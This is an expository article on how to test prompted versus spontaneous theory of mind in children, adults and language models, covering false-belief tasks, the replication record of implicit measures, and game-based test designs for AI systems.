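# Prompted and spontaneous theory of mind in machines: how to test for each and what the results show

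## What prompted and spontaneous mean in a theory-of-mind test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. For example, a driver relies on it when a pedestrian steps towards the kerb while looking at her phone. People can't see each other's beliefs, so they have to infer them from what others have seen, said and done. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees (Leslie, 1994). Developmental psychologists then studied theory of mind extensively in children, and computer scientists have more recently applied the children's tests to machines.

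Most of those tests are prompted, meaning that their wording, cues or answer options direct the test-taker to a mental state, usually through a plain question about what somebody believes or where somebody will look. Spontaneous use of theory of mind means taking another's mental state into account when nothing in the test prompts it. A program can do the first without the second. For example, it may correctly report a customer's mistaken belief when asked, but ignore that belief when writing the customer an email.

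### The Sally-Anne task and its question

The best-known test is a short puppet play. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"

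The child knows that the marble is in the box. To answer "the basket", the child has to put that knowledge aside and reason from what Sally saw. Psychologists call this a false-belief task because Sally's belief is false. The belief has to be false because, if Sally had watched Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly by naming its real location without thinking about Sally. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Children can generally do the task by about age four.

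The question itself helps the child answer it. A child watching the play might be more interested in something else, such as Anne taking something that isn't hers, but the question directs attention to Sally, the marble and what Sally will do next. It also leaves only two plausible answers, because the play has only two containers. A child who had not thought about what Sally knows now has a reason to start. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, regard this as the task's fatal weakness. Michal Kosinski encountered a similar problem when he gave such stories to language models. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), he points out that merely mentioning a character's belief hints that it is wrong, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it.

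The question can also hide what a test-taker understands. Gurney and colleagues cite evidence that children with better impulse control do better on classic theory-of-mind tasks. Some of the children who fail may therefore know what Sally thinks but blurt out where the marble really is. An adult might answer "the box" after reasoning that Sally knows Anne's habits and expects her to take the marble. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the test-taker failed to grasp what Sally thinks, and the question may have contributed to a right one.

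Tests for machines still use direct questions about mental states. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the exact wording that one team used for ToMBench, a collection of theory-of-mind items. The model receives a passage, a question about a character's mental state and four options, and must answer with a single letter. For the belief questions in FANToM, a collection built on dialogues, the same team had the model choose between two answers. Leading language models now routinely pass classic false-belief tasks, but this is fairly weak evidence of what they do with a belief that nobody has pointed out to them.

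### How Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun draw the line

In a theoretical argument, Gurney and colleagues classify reasoning about minds by what triggers it. In prompted reasoning, an agent needs an explicit cue, fixed in advance, to know when to start thinking about someone's mind. The cue can be deliberate, as when an adult asks a misbehaving child how the other children must feel, or unintended, as when the child has the same thoughts after overhearing two adults discuss someone else's bad behaviour.

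Gurney and colleagues base their account of spontaneous theory of mind on the psychology of thoughts that pop into people's heads. Morewedge, Giblin and Norton (2014), in *The (Perceived) Meaning of Spontaneous Thoughts*, describe such thoughts as the product of mental processes that people neither control nor have access to. Gurney and colleagues call the unintentional mental processes that produce such thoughts "spontaneous reasoning", and describe spontaneous theory of mind as resting on "unintentional, possibly uncontrollable cognitive functions".

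They considered the word "unprompted" but "shied away from" it because it puts too much weight on stimuli that have nothing else to do with the reasoning. Their one-sentence explanation probably means that "unprompted" describes a thought only by a missing cue, while they wanted a word for how such thoughts arrive, unbidden and often without explanation. They rejected "intentional" and "deliberate" as names for the prompted kind because those words leave out the outside stimulus. Yet their introduction defines "spontaneous", in brackets, as "unprompted". That part of the definition is more useful for building a test, because a tester can check whether a cue was present but not whether a thought was unbidden.

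Gurney and colleagues use a checkout queue as their main example. A shopper sees luxuries in the basket ahead and supposes that the person is celebrating, perhaps a promotion. Then a friend whispers that the purchase is wasteful, and the shopper may see the basket differently. Gurney and colleagues then replace the shopper with an AI shopping assistant and the friend with the assistant's developer. An assistant primed to look for overspending may bring up the budget and spoil the celebration, while one without that cue may keep quiet as the customer overdraws the account. They don't claim that either design is better. Replacing the friend is the important step because the prompt now comes from a choice the developer made long before the assistant served any customer.

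They therefore argue that a field which runs only prompted tests can end up confirming abilities that aren't there. A model can learn the expected answer to a familiar kind of question without representing the relevant mental state, and it may then fail when the social setting changes slightly. They cite Kosinski's report that a language model passed standard false-belief tests, and Tomer Ullman's finding that minor changes to the stories led to failure. They also hypothesise, but do not test, that building prompts into AI systems may make the systems generalise worse. On their account, a machine with adult-level social intelligence should be able to answer when someone asks, and also to notice without being asked that a person is searching for something and offer to help.

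The three researchers write in the paper that most machine studies use direct questions about a hidden mental state, but that some approaches hint at spontaneous theory of mind, "contingent on how one views training and validation." Understanding that condition requires a few terms from machine learning.

### What training adds

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. It can write whole answers by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation and adding it to the text. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve a measured quantity, called the training objective. In the first and longest stage of training, the objective is accuracy in predicting the next word or fragment across an enormous collection of writing.

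Developers then use post-training to shape the model into something like an assistant. They may train it to imitate worked examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or an action, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many recent models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer.

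During training, developers need to know whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its training cases. Validation means checking the model during training, on cases set aside for this, to choose settings or decide when to stop. A held-out test uses cases kept out of training and usually comes at the end. Those cases may differ from the training cases a little, for instance by using new names in the same plot, or a great deal.

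Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, provide a compact example of all three ingredients. They built a small language model from scratch and trained it on nothing but Sally-Anne stories, each followed by a question about where one character believes an object to be. The training objective was to give the right answer to that question. The held-out test posed nested questions that the network had never met, such as where Oliver thinks Jack believes the object to be. For each level of difficulty they also set aside 8 of 120 story structures. The network answered almost all of the simple questions correctly. On the singly nested ones, with three containers to choose from, its average accuracy ranged from about 56 to 79 per cent as the stories varied in complexity, where guessing would give 33. (Chance is a lenient standard here, since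 a network that ignored the nesting and just reported Jack's belief would sometimes be right too.)

Wang and Wang call this generalisation spontaneous, and it is in the sense that nobody trained the network on nested beliefs. But every training and test case included a question about a belief, so the network didn't have to work out that beliefs are worth attending to.

Gurney and colleagues make a similar point about other systems, writing that the prompts given to machines often sit in "their design, training, and tasks". In PsychSim, a platform for simulating human behaviour, the researcher sets how many steps ahead an agent should consider other agents' actions. Gurney and colleagues compare this to telling the players of a repeated game how many rounds they will play. They say that ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict the moves of other artificial agents, "only knows one type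 of question". Nobody needs to state that question at test time, so the system seems to predict behaviour unprompted unless one also counts the training, which repeated the question thousands of times.

### Four claims that share one word

Writers who call a machine's theory of mind spontaneous may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

In its most modest sense, "spontaneous" means only that the test contained no question, instruction, cue or answer option that pointed to a mental state. A tester can establish this by reading the materials, but it does not show whether the subject took any account of the other person's mental state.

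A further claim is that the subject took the mental state into account without being told to, because doing so was useful. People do this constantly. For example, someone asked to pass the salt might first check which of two salt cellars the other diner can see. Westra, in *Spontaneous Mindreading*, uses "spontaneous" for a process that is fast and unconscious but still responds to a person's goals and background knowledge. Spontaneous use, as defined at the start, is closest to this claim, but it doesn't require speed or unconsciousness, which would be hard to establish in a machine.

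Automatic use is a stronger condition than spontaneous use, because the subject computes the other's mental state even when doing so is irrelevant or harmful to the subject's own task. O'Grady, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic*, complain that psychologists use the two words interchangeably, and they illustrate the difference with eyesight. Seeing in colour is automatic, since a person with normal vision cannot switch it off. Seeing in focus is spontaneous, since it happens fast and without a decision, but only when attention calls for it. Gurney and colleagues' phrase "possibly uncontrollable" is closer to automatic use. Their example of a machine that offers help to someone who is searching is spontaneous use, because what the person is looking for is relevant to the machine's task of helping.

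When Kosinski wrote that theory of mind may have "spontaneously emerged", he meant that it may have arisen as a by-product while developers trained the models for other ends. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) likewise explains the claim by the fact that nobody had designed or trained the models specifically for theory-of-mind tasks. Kosinski reasoned that human writing is full of people with differing beliefs, so a program that must predict such writing benefits from keeping track of those beliefs. His tests, however, were prompted, because the model had to complete sentences such as "She believes that the bag is full of". To weaken the hint in the word "believes", he added an indirect version, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating something that the model has to name. This version removes the word, but the sentence still stops where only Sam's belief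 can supply the ending.

The title softened over time. By August 2023 it was *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, and the journal version, published in November 2024, dropped the word "spontaneously". The original title could be read to mean that the models think about other minds unasked, which the experiments did not test.

### A criterion that a tester can observe

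The psychological definition is hard to apply to machines. Moors (2016), writing about automatic processes in people, defines control as requiring a goal. A tester can usually make a fair guess at a person's goal, or ask. A language model has several possible goals, including the user's instruction and the training objective. But the training objective is a quantity the developers chose to improve, and the finished model doesn't necessarily have it as a goal of its own. Until someone settles which goal counts, "uncontrollable" and "unintentional" have no clear meaning for the model. Everything a language model writes is also prompted in a weak sense, because it writes only in response to some input.

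Asking the subject what it was thinking doesn't help much. Gurney and colleagues concede that even people's reports of their own thought processes can't be objectively verified. A model's reasoning trace resembles such a report, and it is useful when it mentions what the user doesn't know. But the trace is more text from the same model, and the user's belief may have affected the answer even if the trace never mentions it.

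A tester can observe whether a subject's behaviour depends on another person's mental state. The tester writes two versions of a scene that differ, as nearly as possible, only in what the other person has had the chance to learn, and removes every question, instruction and answer option that points to that person's mind. If the subject acts differently in the two versions, in the way the difference in belief calls for, this is evidence of spontaneous use. To test for automatic use, the tester also gives the subject a task where the other person's belief is useless or a hindrance, and checks whether it still affects the subject's behaviour.

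O'Grady and colleagues similarly classify human experiments by what the instructions contain. Their participants count dots in a picture that also shows a figure facing some of the dots. In explicit versions, people must sometimes report what the figure can see. In implicit versions they never have to, but the instructions mention the figure or its view, perhaps only to tell people to ignore it. In uncued versions, the instructions don't mention anyone's perspective. The implicit category is a warning for anyone who writes test prompts, because an instruction to disregard what the user believes is also a cue to think about it.

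### The test and the training

A report of any result should therefore state separately whether the test contained a question or cue about a mind and whether the training did. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Training included questions about minds | Training included no such questions |
|---|---|---|
| **The test includes a question about a mind** | A quiz program practises on thousands of stories that end "Where will she look?" and then gets a new story with the same ending. | A program that has only learned to predict the next word in ordinary prose reads that Dad was out when Mum moved the cake. The tester asks where Dad thinks the cake is. |
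| **The test includes no such question** | A home robot earned reward in training for correctly stating what each family member knows. Its owner now says only "Tidy the hall", and the robot tells Grandma, who was out, where it put her keys. | A courier robot earned reward in training only for parcels delivered on time. It finds that a customer missed the notice about a new pick-up point, and messages him the address. |

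The boundary between the columns is less sharp than the one between the rows. Ordinary prose contains many questions about what people think, so the training material for the program in the upper right cell includes some, even though nobody chose it for that purpose. Training can also reward inferences about what people think without ever asking for them. The courier robot delivers more parcels on time if it notices which customers have out-of-date beliefs, and in that sense its reward favours attention to those beliefs. Kosinski had this situation in mind for text prediction.

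Anyone with the test materials can tell which row a result belongs in, but placing it in a column requires knowledge of the training data and rewards, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model.

### One scene in two versions

Suppose Marta has booked room 4 for a client meeting on Thursday. While she is on a long flight, her colleague Jonas moves the meeting to room 9, and no notice goes out. An AI assistant with access to the calendar, its change history and Marta's travel plans could face either of two tests.

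In the prompted version, Jonas asks the assistant which room Marta thinks the meeting is in. The correct answer is room 4. This is the Sally-Anne task in an office setting. Like the experimenter's question in that task, Jonas's question singles out the relevant details, here Marta and the room, from everything else in the calendar, and raises the possibility that she is wrong about the room.

In the other version, Marta lands and asks the assistant herself for a checklist for setting up the projector before Thursday's meeting. She doesn't mention the room. An assistant that does only what she asked will write a good checklist, but she will still take the projector to room 4. An assistant that takes her belief into account will also tell her that Jonas has moved the meeting to room 9.

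That extra line doesn't yet show that the assistant considered what Marta knows, because some assistants might mention every recent calendar change to everybody. The tester needs a second scene in which Marta was in the office and agreed to the move, then sent the same request word for word. She already knows about the move in this scene, so an assistant that warns her in both scenes is following a habit. Only an assistant that warns her more often when she doesn't know is responding to the difference in her knowledge, or to something that goes along with it, such as the word "flight" in her travel plans. The wording of the request also matters, because if Marta had written "in room 4", the assistant could have caught the error by comparing two room numbers, without considering what she had or hadn't seen.

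A positive result here would show spontaneous use but would not test for automatic use, because the assistant's job is to help Marta and knowing what she believes is useful for that. To test for automatic use, the tester could have Jonas ask which room the meeting is in and check whether Marta's mistake makes the assistant more likely to answer "room 4", even though her belief is irrelevant to his question. If the developer had rewarded the assistant during post-training for spotting users with out-of-date information, the warning to Marta would belong in the left-hand column of the table, with the robot and Grandma's keys. A standing instruction to look out for users' misunderstandings would change the row rather than the column, because the cue would then be part of the test.

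The two versions also have to run in separate conversations, because Jonas's question and the assistant's reply would otherwise cue the model when it answers Marta's request for a checklist. Researchers sometimes add such a cue on purpose. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that asks the model about a character's mental state, then places that question and the model's answer before a question about the character's behaviour. It reports that the benefit varies with the type of question that follows.

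## What psychologists learned from tests that ask no question

Developmental psychologists found that a test question can itself prompt people to think about what someone else believes, long before anyone gave the Sally-Anne task to a language model. Many of the children they wanted to study were also too young to answer such a question. So they invented measures based on where people look, how long they look, or how fast they press a button. Some of the most famous results later failed to replicate, for reasons that also matter when testing a machine without asking it anything.

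### Why they dropped the question

Children younger than about four typically fail the standard false-belief task, according to *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, but they may struggle with the question rather than with the idea of a false belief. To answer correctly, they have to hold back the real location and work out what the adult wants to know. A three-year-old might take "Where will she look?" to mean "Where should she look?" and give the real location to be helpful. Some psychologists think that theory of mind is present from infancy, which Kaltefleiter (2022) calls the conceptual continuity view. They attribute the failures to the demands of answering. In their favour, *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* cites evidence that where children under four look shows they take a false belief into account before they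 can answer the question correctly.

A question can also change what a child looks at. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes an experiment in which toddlers saw two characters, each linked to a box. A narrator said that one character "knows" the object is in his box and that the other "thinks" it is in his. Before the narrator asked where the object was, children aged 27 months (199 children) and 36 months (131 children) preferred to look at the knower's box. After the question, their preference switched, though the effect was smaller. Zimmer suggests that the children may have anticipated the question, looked at their answer early, and then explored the other box. A researcher who recorded only where they looked after the question would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which character toddlers trust.

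A study of adults gave psychologists another reason to use tests that ask no question. In 2009 Atsushi Senju and colleagues tested adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that clinicians now include in autism. These adults could say what a mistaken person believed when an experimenter asked, but when they watched a film of such a person, they did not look ahead to the place where that person would search. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* reports that Senju's group also used the looking task with autistic children aged six to eight, and with three-year-olds who had autistic siblings. If the result for adults holds, some people can reason about a belief when asked but don't do so unprompted.

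### Looking longer and looking ahead

The violation-of-expectation method assumes that infants look longer at events that surprise them. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) used it in a wordless test similar to the Sally-Anne play. An infant watched an actor hide a toy in one of two places. The toy then moved to the other place, with or without the actor watching. Finally, the actor searched one of the two places, and the researchers timed how long the infant kept looking.

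When the actor had not seen the toy being moved, infants looked longer if she searched where it really was than if she searched where she had left it. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* gives the usual interpretation, that the infants expected her to act on her belief. Infants who expected people to search wherever a toy really is would have shown the opposite pattern.

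A long look is hard to interpret, though. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman objected within months that infants might be following a rule about behaviour, such as "people search where they last saw the thing", with no notion of belief. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes a variation on the test. One experimenter watched a toy cup go into a yellow box, then closed her doors and didn't see it return to a green one. A second experimenter took her place and reached into one of the boxes. An infant who keeps track of who believes what has no reason to expect the second experimenter to share the first one's mistake. The paper reports that infants generalized the first experimenter's belief to the second, which is a problem for the claim that infants attribute beliefs to particular people.

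Anticipatory looking uses the moment before the action. Victoria Southgate, Senju and Gergely Csibra published the best-known version in 2007, with two-year-olds. It runs roughly as follows, according to *Social cognitive impairment and autism* and *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*:

1. A puppet hides an object in the left or right box while an actor watches. Two little doors light up, a chime sounds, and the actor reaches through the door at the correct box. After a few rounds, the light and chime tell the child that a reach is coming.
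2. In the test, the puppet puts a ball in one box. A phone rings behind the actor and she turns round. While her back is turned, the puppet moves the ball to the second box, then takes it out and disappears.
3. The light and chime come on again, and an eye tracker records where the child looks before the actor moves.

If the ball stayed in the second box, a child might look there only because that's where the ball is, so the puppet takes it away.

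Senju's group later tested the objection about behavioural rules. Eighteen-month-olds first tried on either an opaque blindfold or one that looked identical but let them see through it. They then watched an actor put on the same kind of blindfold while the puppet removed the object. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold expected her to act on a false belief. Both groups saw the same events, so a rule about visible behaviour can't easily explain why they reacted differently. The study's weakness is that it relied on anticipatory looks, which have turned out to be an unreliable measure.

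### The replication record

*Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* (Kulke, 2018) reports an attempt to replicate four influential anticipatory-looking tasks with the original materials. The researchers preregistered their plans before collecting data. Only one task's result replicated reliably, and it disappeared when the researchers removed other differences between the conditions that could have produced it.

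Attempts to replicate the findings with young children were little more successful. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds on four measures and did not replicate the earlier results for anticipatory looking or for an interactive task. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, 7 of 22 infants looked first to where the actor believed the ball was, which is no better than chance. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* describes two preregistered studies in which the earlier results did not appear even with increasingly realistic films. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) set out to build on the infant findings, began by trying to repeat them, and ended up publishing the four attempts as a paper in its own right.

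Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy collected 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. According to Zimmer's dissertation, they found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes with every method.

A more basic problem in many of these studies was that children often failed to look ahead even in the opening trials, when the actor knew exactly where the object was. Researchers had to exclude many of them, because the test can't show what a child thinks the actor believes if the child never looks ahead. Renée Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Southgate, who had all reported positive findings, took up problems of this kind in a 2018 commentary on the failed replications. Their defence is fair, but if anticipatory looking is too insensitive for a failure to count, it's also a shaky basis for the original successes. The replicators' inexperience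 doesn't explain every failure either, since a large two-laboratory attempt to repeat the 2007 study also failed, even though some of the original researchers took part.

The defenders can also point to other measures, including positive results from helping and communication games. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested 118 fifteen-month-olds and found that they evaluated characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location had spoiled the outcome. In the title of their reply to Baillargeon's commentary, a group of sceptics wrote "We don't know yet" about whether infants understand false beliefs, and that still seems about right.

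The failures also weaken the finding about autism. Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism*, note that some studies have found no spontaneous belief reasoning even in adults without autism. If those adults don't reliably look ahead, it means little that autistic adults don't either. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, therefore rebuilt the looking task with more trials and matched true-belief conditions, and varied how much the viewer had to inhibit in the false-belief trials. Autistic and non-autistic adults did equally well on a task that asked about belief, but their results differed on the looking task, which asked no question. Because this better design gives some support to the gap Senju described, I would not dismiss that gap along with the infant findings.

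### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies is a consortium, founded in 2015, that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. Its second project recruited researchers who had published the original findings and others who had failed to repeat them, and had them agree on the films and the analysis in advance. Before testing false beliefs, they wanted to know whether viewers distinguish an agent who knows something from one who doesn't, because a viewer who can't do that is unlikely to keep track of a false belief.

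Their film shows a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out at one of two exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows, disappearing inside the tunnel for a few seconds. In four opening trials, the bear always comes out on the mouse's side. In the test trials, the mouse hides in one box and then switches to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear sees the switch. In the ignorance condition, the bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel but then leaves through a door and returns only once the mouse is in its final hiding place. The bear then enters the tunnel, the picture freezes for four seconds, and the researchers measure which exit the viewer looks at first and how the viewer divides looking time between the two exits.

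Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, analysed data from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The films solved the earlier problem, since both groups looked ahead to the correct exit in the opening trials. In the test, adults behaved as predicted. Their share of looking time at the mouse's exit was an estimated 20 percentage points higher when the bear knew where the mouse was, according to the full report, which Zimmer reprints. Calculated from the report's figures, the shares were about 58 per cent when the bear knew and 38 per cent when it did not.

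The toddlers did the reverse, looking at the mouse's exit about 56 per cent of the time when the bear knew and about 66 per cent when it didn't. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a model with a difference between the conditions and one without. For the toddlers' looking time it was 21, which counts as strong evidence for a difference, but in the wrong direction. For their first looks it was 2.4, which is weak evidence either way.

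Nobody knows why this happened. The delay between the first hiding and the test was slightly longer in the ignorance condition, so toddlers may have forgotten the first box. Or they may have had too much to follow. Adults glanced back and forth between bear and mouse more often when the bear was watching, while toddlers mostly kept their eyes on the mouse. On the most generous interpretation, the toddlers realised the bear was lost and expected the mouse to help by giving away its own hiding place. The researchers call these explanations speculation after the fact.

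The adult result is the best evidence so far that people spontaneously take account of what someone has seen. But when the bear was ignorant, adults tended to look at the wrong exit, even though the bear had no reason to favour either one. They may have been using a rough rule that ignorance leads to mistakes. The study didn't test false beliefs, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2007 result.

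*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) looks back on a decade of ManyBabies. It reports that several of the projects, including this one, found nothing or the opposite of what they predicted, and that larger samples "sharpened rather than resolved" the problems of measurement. A large sample can establish that one group looked longer, but not whether a long look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference. The paper recommends combining behavioural, neural and physiological measures.

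The recent study *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* tested whether another person's false belief about where an object is distorts an infant's own memory of its location. Nine-month-olds' pupil responses showed this distortion, but their anticipatory looks showed no systematic pattern. Eighteen-month-olds did not show the error, and they looked towards the object's real location whether the other person was right or wrong.

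### The dot perspective task and the arrow

Someone watching a film has no job to do, so taking the bear's view costs nothing, and the film can't test for automatic use.

In 2010 Dana Samson and colleagues introduced a task in which another person's view does interfere with the participant's own judgement. *The self-consistency effect seen on the Dot Perspective Task* (Vestner, Balsys and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the participant first sees a number and then a picture of a room with a person in it, facing left or right. There are dots on the left wall, the right wall or both, and the participant has to decide as quickly as possible whether the number matches the dots. Suppose the number is two, and there is one dot in front of the person and one behind. The participant can see both, so the answer is yes, but the person in the picture can see only one. People answer more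 slowly in such cases than when they and the person see the same dots, although the person's view is irrelevant to the task. Many psychologists took this as evidence that adults can't help computing what others see.

Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues (2014) then replaced the person with an arrow and found a slowdown of about the same size. Another team found it with a camera too. A plain rectangle produces no slowdown, as Gurney and colleagues point out, so the effect may depend on the object in the middle of the room pointing somewhere. An arrow has no view of the room for anyone to compute, but it draws attention to one wall, and the dots on the other wall then take longer to count.

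Cecilia Heyes, one of Santiesteban's co-authors, calls such processes "submentalising". She argues that ordinary mechanisms of attention and memory can produce behaviour that looks like reasoning about minds. She makes a similar argument about infants, who may look longer at a scene because it seems new compared with what they saw earlier. Vestner and colleagues also conclude that the dot effect comes from general attention cueing. Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, considered the possibility that the looking tasks that replicate are the ones people can solve using low-level processes.

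Because arrows cause an equal delay, the slowdown alone is no longer evidence of perspective-taking. People may still be registering the pictured person's view, since two different processes could cause equal delays and a person in a picture might set off both. Gardner, Taylor and colleagues (2018) found in *'Spontaneous' Visual Perspective-Taking Mediated by Attention Orienting that is Voluntary* that the shift of attention is voluntary rather than a reflex, which complicates Heyes's account. That would mean the effect isn't automatic even if attention explains it.

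### Spontaneous but not automatic

O'Grady and colleagues thought that the two camps disagreed partly because their instructions for the dot task differed slightly in how much attention they drew to the figure. They ran five experiments and found that the figure's presence alone did not produce the effect, so the effect isn't automatic. But simple behavioural rules didn't fully explain it. They concluded that people compute another's perspective quickly and without deciding to, provided that something has directed their attention to it.

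A test of spontaneous use has to make the other person's mental state relevant to what the subject is doing, without mentioning it. If a tester removes every reason to attend to the other person and finds no effect, that rules out automatic use, but the subject might still take the person's view into account whenever it mattered.

Cheng, Main and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind*, came close to this with a computer game. Players chose between two equally attractive goals while another player, a program pursuing its own rewards, played on the same screen. The experimenters told them they could pursue either goal whatever the other player did. Adults and children aged five to seven still tended to choose the goal the other player wasn't heading for. They gave way when the other player revealed its intention first or at the same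 moment, but not when they had revealed their own first. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sense that whoever reveals an intention first has a claim to the goal.

The timing makes a crude rule such as "move away from anything that moves" less plausible, because such a rule would apply whoever went first. However, the conference abstract gives neither the number of players nor the size of the effect. Telling players they could ignore the other player may itself have prompted them to think about that player. The other player's goal mattered to the choice, at least socially, so the game is evidence about spontaneous use of theory of mind, not automatic use.

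### Controls that carry over to any subject

The arrow shows why a test needs a matched control without an agent. The control should remove only the mind and keep anything else that might drive the response, such as direction, movement, timing or wording. In the Marta and projector example, the tester could put the outdated room number on a printed door sign instead of in Marta's head. If the assistant flags the sign as readily as it flags Marta's mistake, it may only be comparing records. A plain rectangle would have been a poor control in the dot task because it lacks a direction as well as a mind.

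In a true-belief control, Marta already knows about the move. In several partial replications, children looked to the correct place when the actor's belief was true and were at chance when it was false. They could have been distinguishing knowledge from ignorance without representing a belief, and the true-belief trials alone would have made them look competent. The two scenes also need to match in length and complexity. ManyBabies 2 couldn't fully match them, and the difference in timing is now one possible explanation for its toddler result.

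The tester should also decide in advance on the measure, the direction of the expected effect, and a check that the measure works. In ManyBabies 2, the toddlers' first looks gave weak evidence and their looking time gave strong evidence, so a researcher who chose the measure afterwards could have reported either. Recording the expected direction matters even more, because without a prediction somebody could have presented the toddlers' reversed result as evidence that they expect mice to help lost bears. For Marta's assistant, the tester would write down beforehand what counts as a warning about the room, and confirm that the assistant can find the change in the calendar when asked in a separate conversation.

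## Designing a test that calls for an action

A free-text reply like the one from Marta's assistant is hard to score, so several researchers have built games in which the right move depends on what another player believes or wants. No question in these games mentions that belief or desire.

### Building the task

The designer first chooses the model's role. The model is a spectator in the Sally-Anne play and in SimpleToM, a set of stories that asks what a character will do without using words such as "think". Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, point out that a spectator can correctly predict where Sally will look by using the kind of behavioural rule that Perner and Ruffman suspected in infants. A participant may use the same rule, but must also work out what the prediction means for its own action.

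The next step is to set a payoff that makes the other person's belief matter. The point values below come from a game in Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026). A teammate, B, must name the object in a bag, and a correct answer earns the team one point. The player may tell B the answer first, which deducts half a point.

| Points for the team | B already knows | B is mistaken |
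|---|---|---|
| Tell B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass | 1 | 0 |

If the two cases are equally common, players who always tell B and players who always pass both average 0.5 points a turn. A player who tells B only when B is mistaken averages 0.75. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily, so the tie between always telling and always passing is a coincidence.

*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general way to check whether a task requires any attention to the other player. The designer takes two possible partners, finds the best strategy for playing with one, and calculates how much reward the player would lose by using it with the other. If the player would lose nothing, it doesn't need to know which partner it has.

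The list of actions needs care because, like a set of answer options, it can hint at the answer. A player who can only "tell B" or "do nothing" gets a hint that B may not know something. Adding actions with other uses weakens the hint but also makes it harder to say which action is right.

Instructions can provide even stronger cues. The prompt for the treasure-hunt game in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) defines theory of mind and tells the model to consider its own and the other player's. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an instruction helps. In their game, two language models each receive a profession and the same four words, and have to choose the same word without communicating. When neither knows the other's profession, the sensible choice is the common word that is unrelated to either profession. Most of the 14 models succeeded in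 10 to 30 per cent of these games when the prompt told them to reflect on the other player's identity and knowledge, and almost never with plainer prompts. Each model's success rate is based on only ten games. Even the plainer prompts stated who knew what, so every version contained cues.

Finally, the correct answers have to be balanced across cases, so that no fixed response scores above chance. B also has to leave the room in some cases without ending up mistaken. Otherwise, the rule "tell B if B has left" would score full marks.

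### Ackerman's game of asking, telling and passing

The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The players start in a room with several containers. They can't see inside them, but anyone in the room notices whatever goes in or out. Players outside know only who enters and leaves. At the end of each scenario the game master announces which player will have to name the contents of which container. The model can then ask a player what a container holds, tell a player what it holds, or pass. Asking and telling are private, and each carries a half-point penalty. Passing carries no penalty, and players may lie.

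In one scenario, all four players are in the room with an empty bag, box and basket. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. The game master will ask B what is in the bag. The solution runs as follows:

1. B last saw an apple in the bag and was outside when D swapped it, so B believes that the bag holds an apple.
2. A was in the room throughout and knows that it holds a ball.
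3. B is on A's team, so B's wrong answer would cost the team a point it could have had.
4. Telling B about the ball costs half a point and secures a whole one. Passing earns nothing.

A should therefore tell B that the bag holds a ball. If B had left after the swap, A should have passed.

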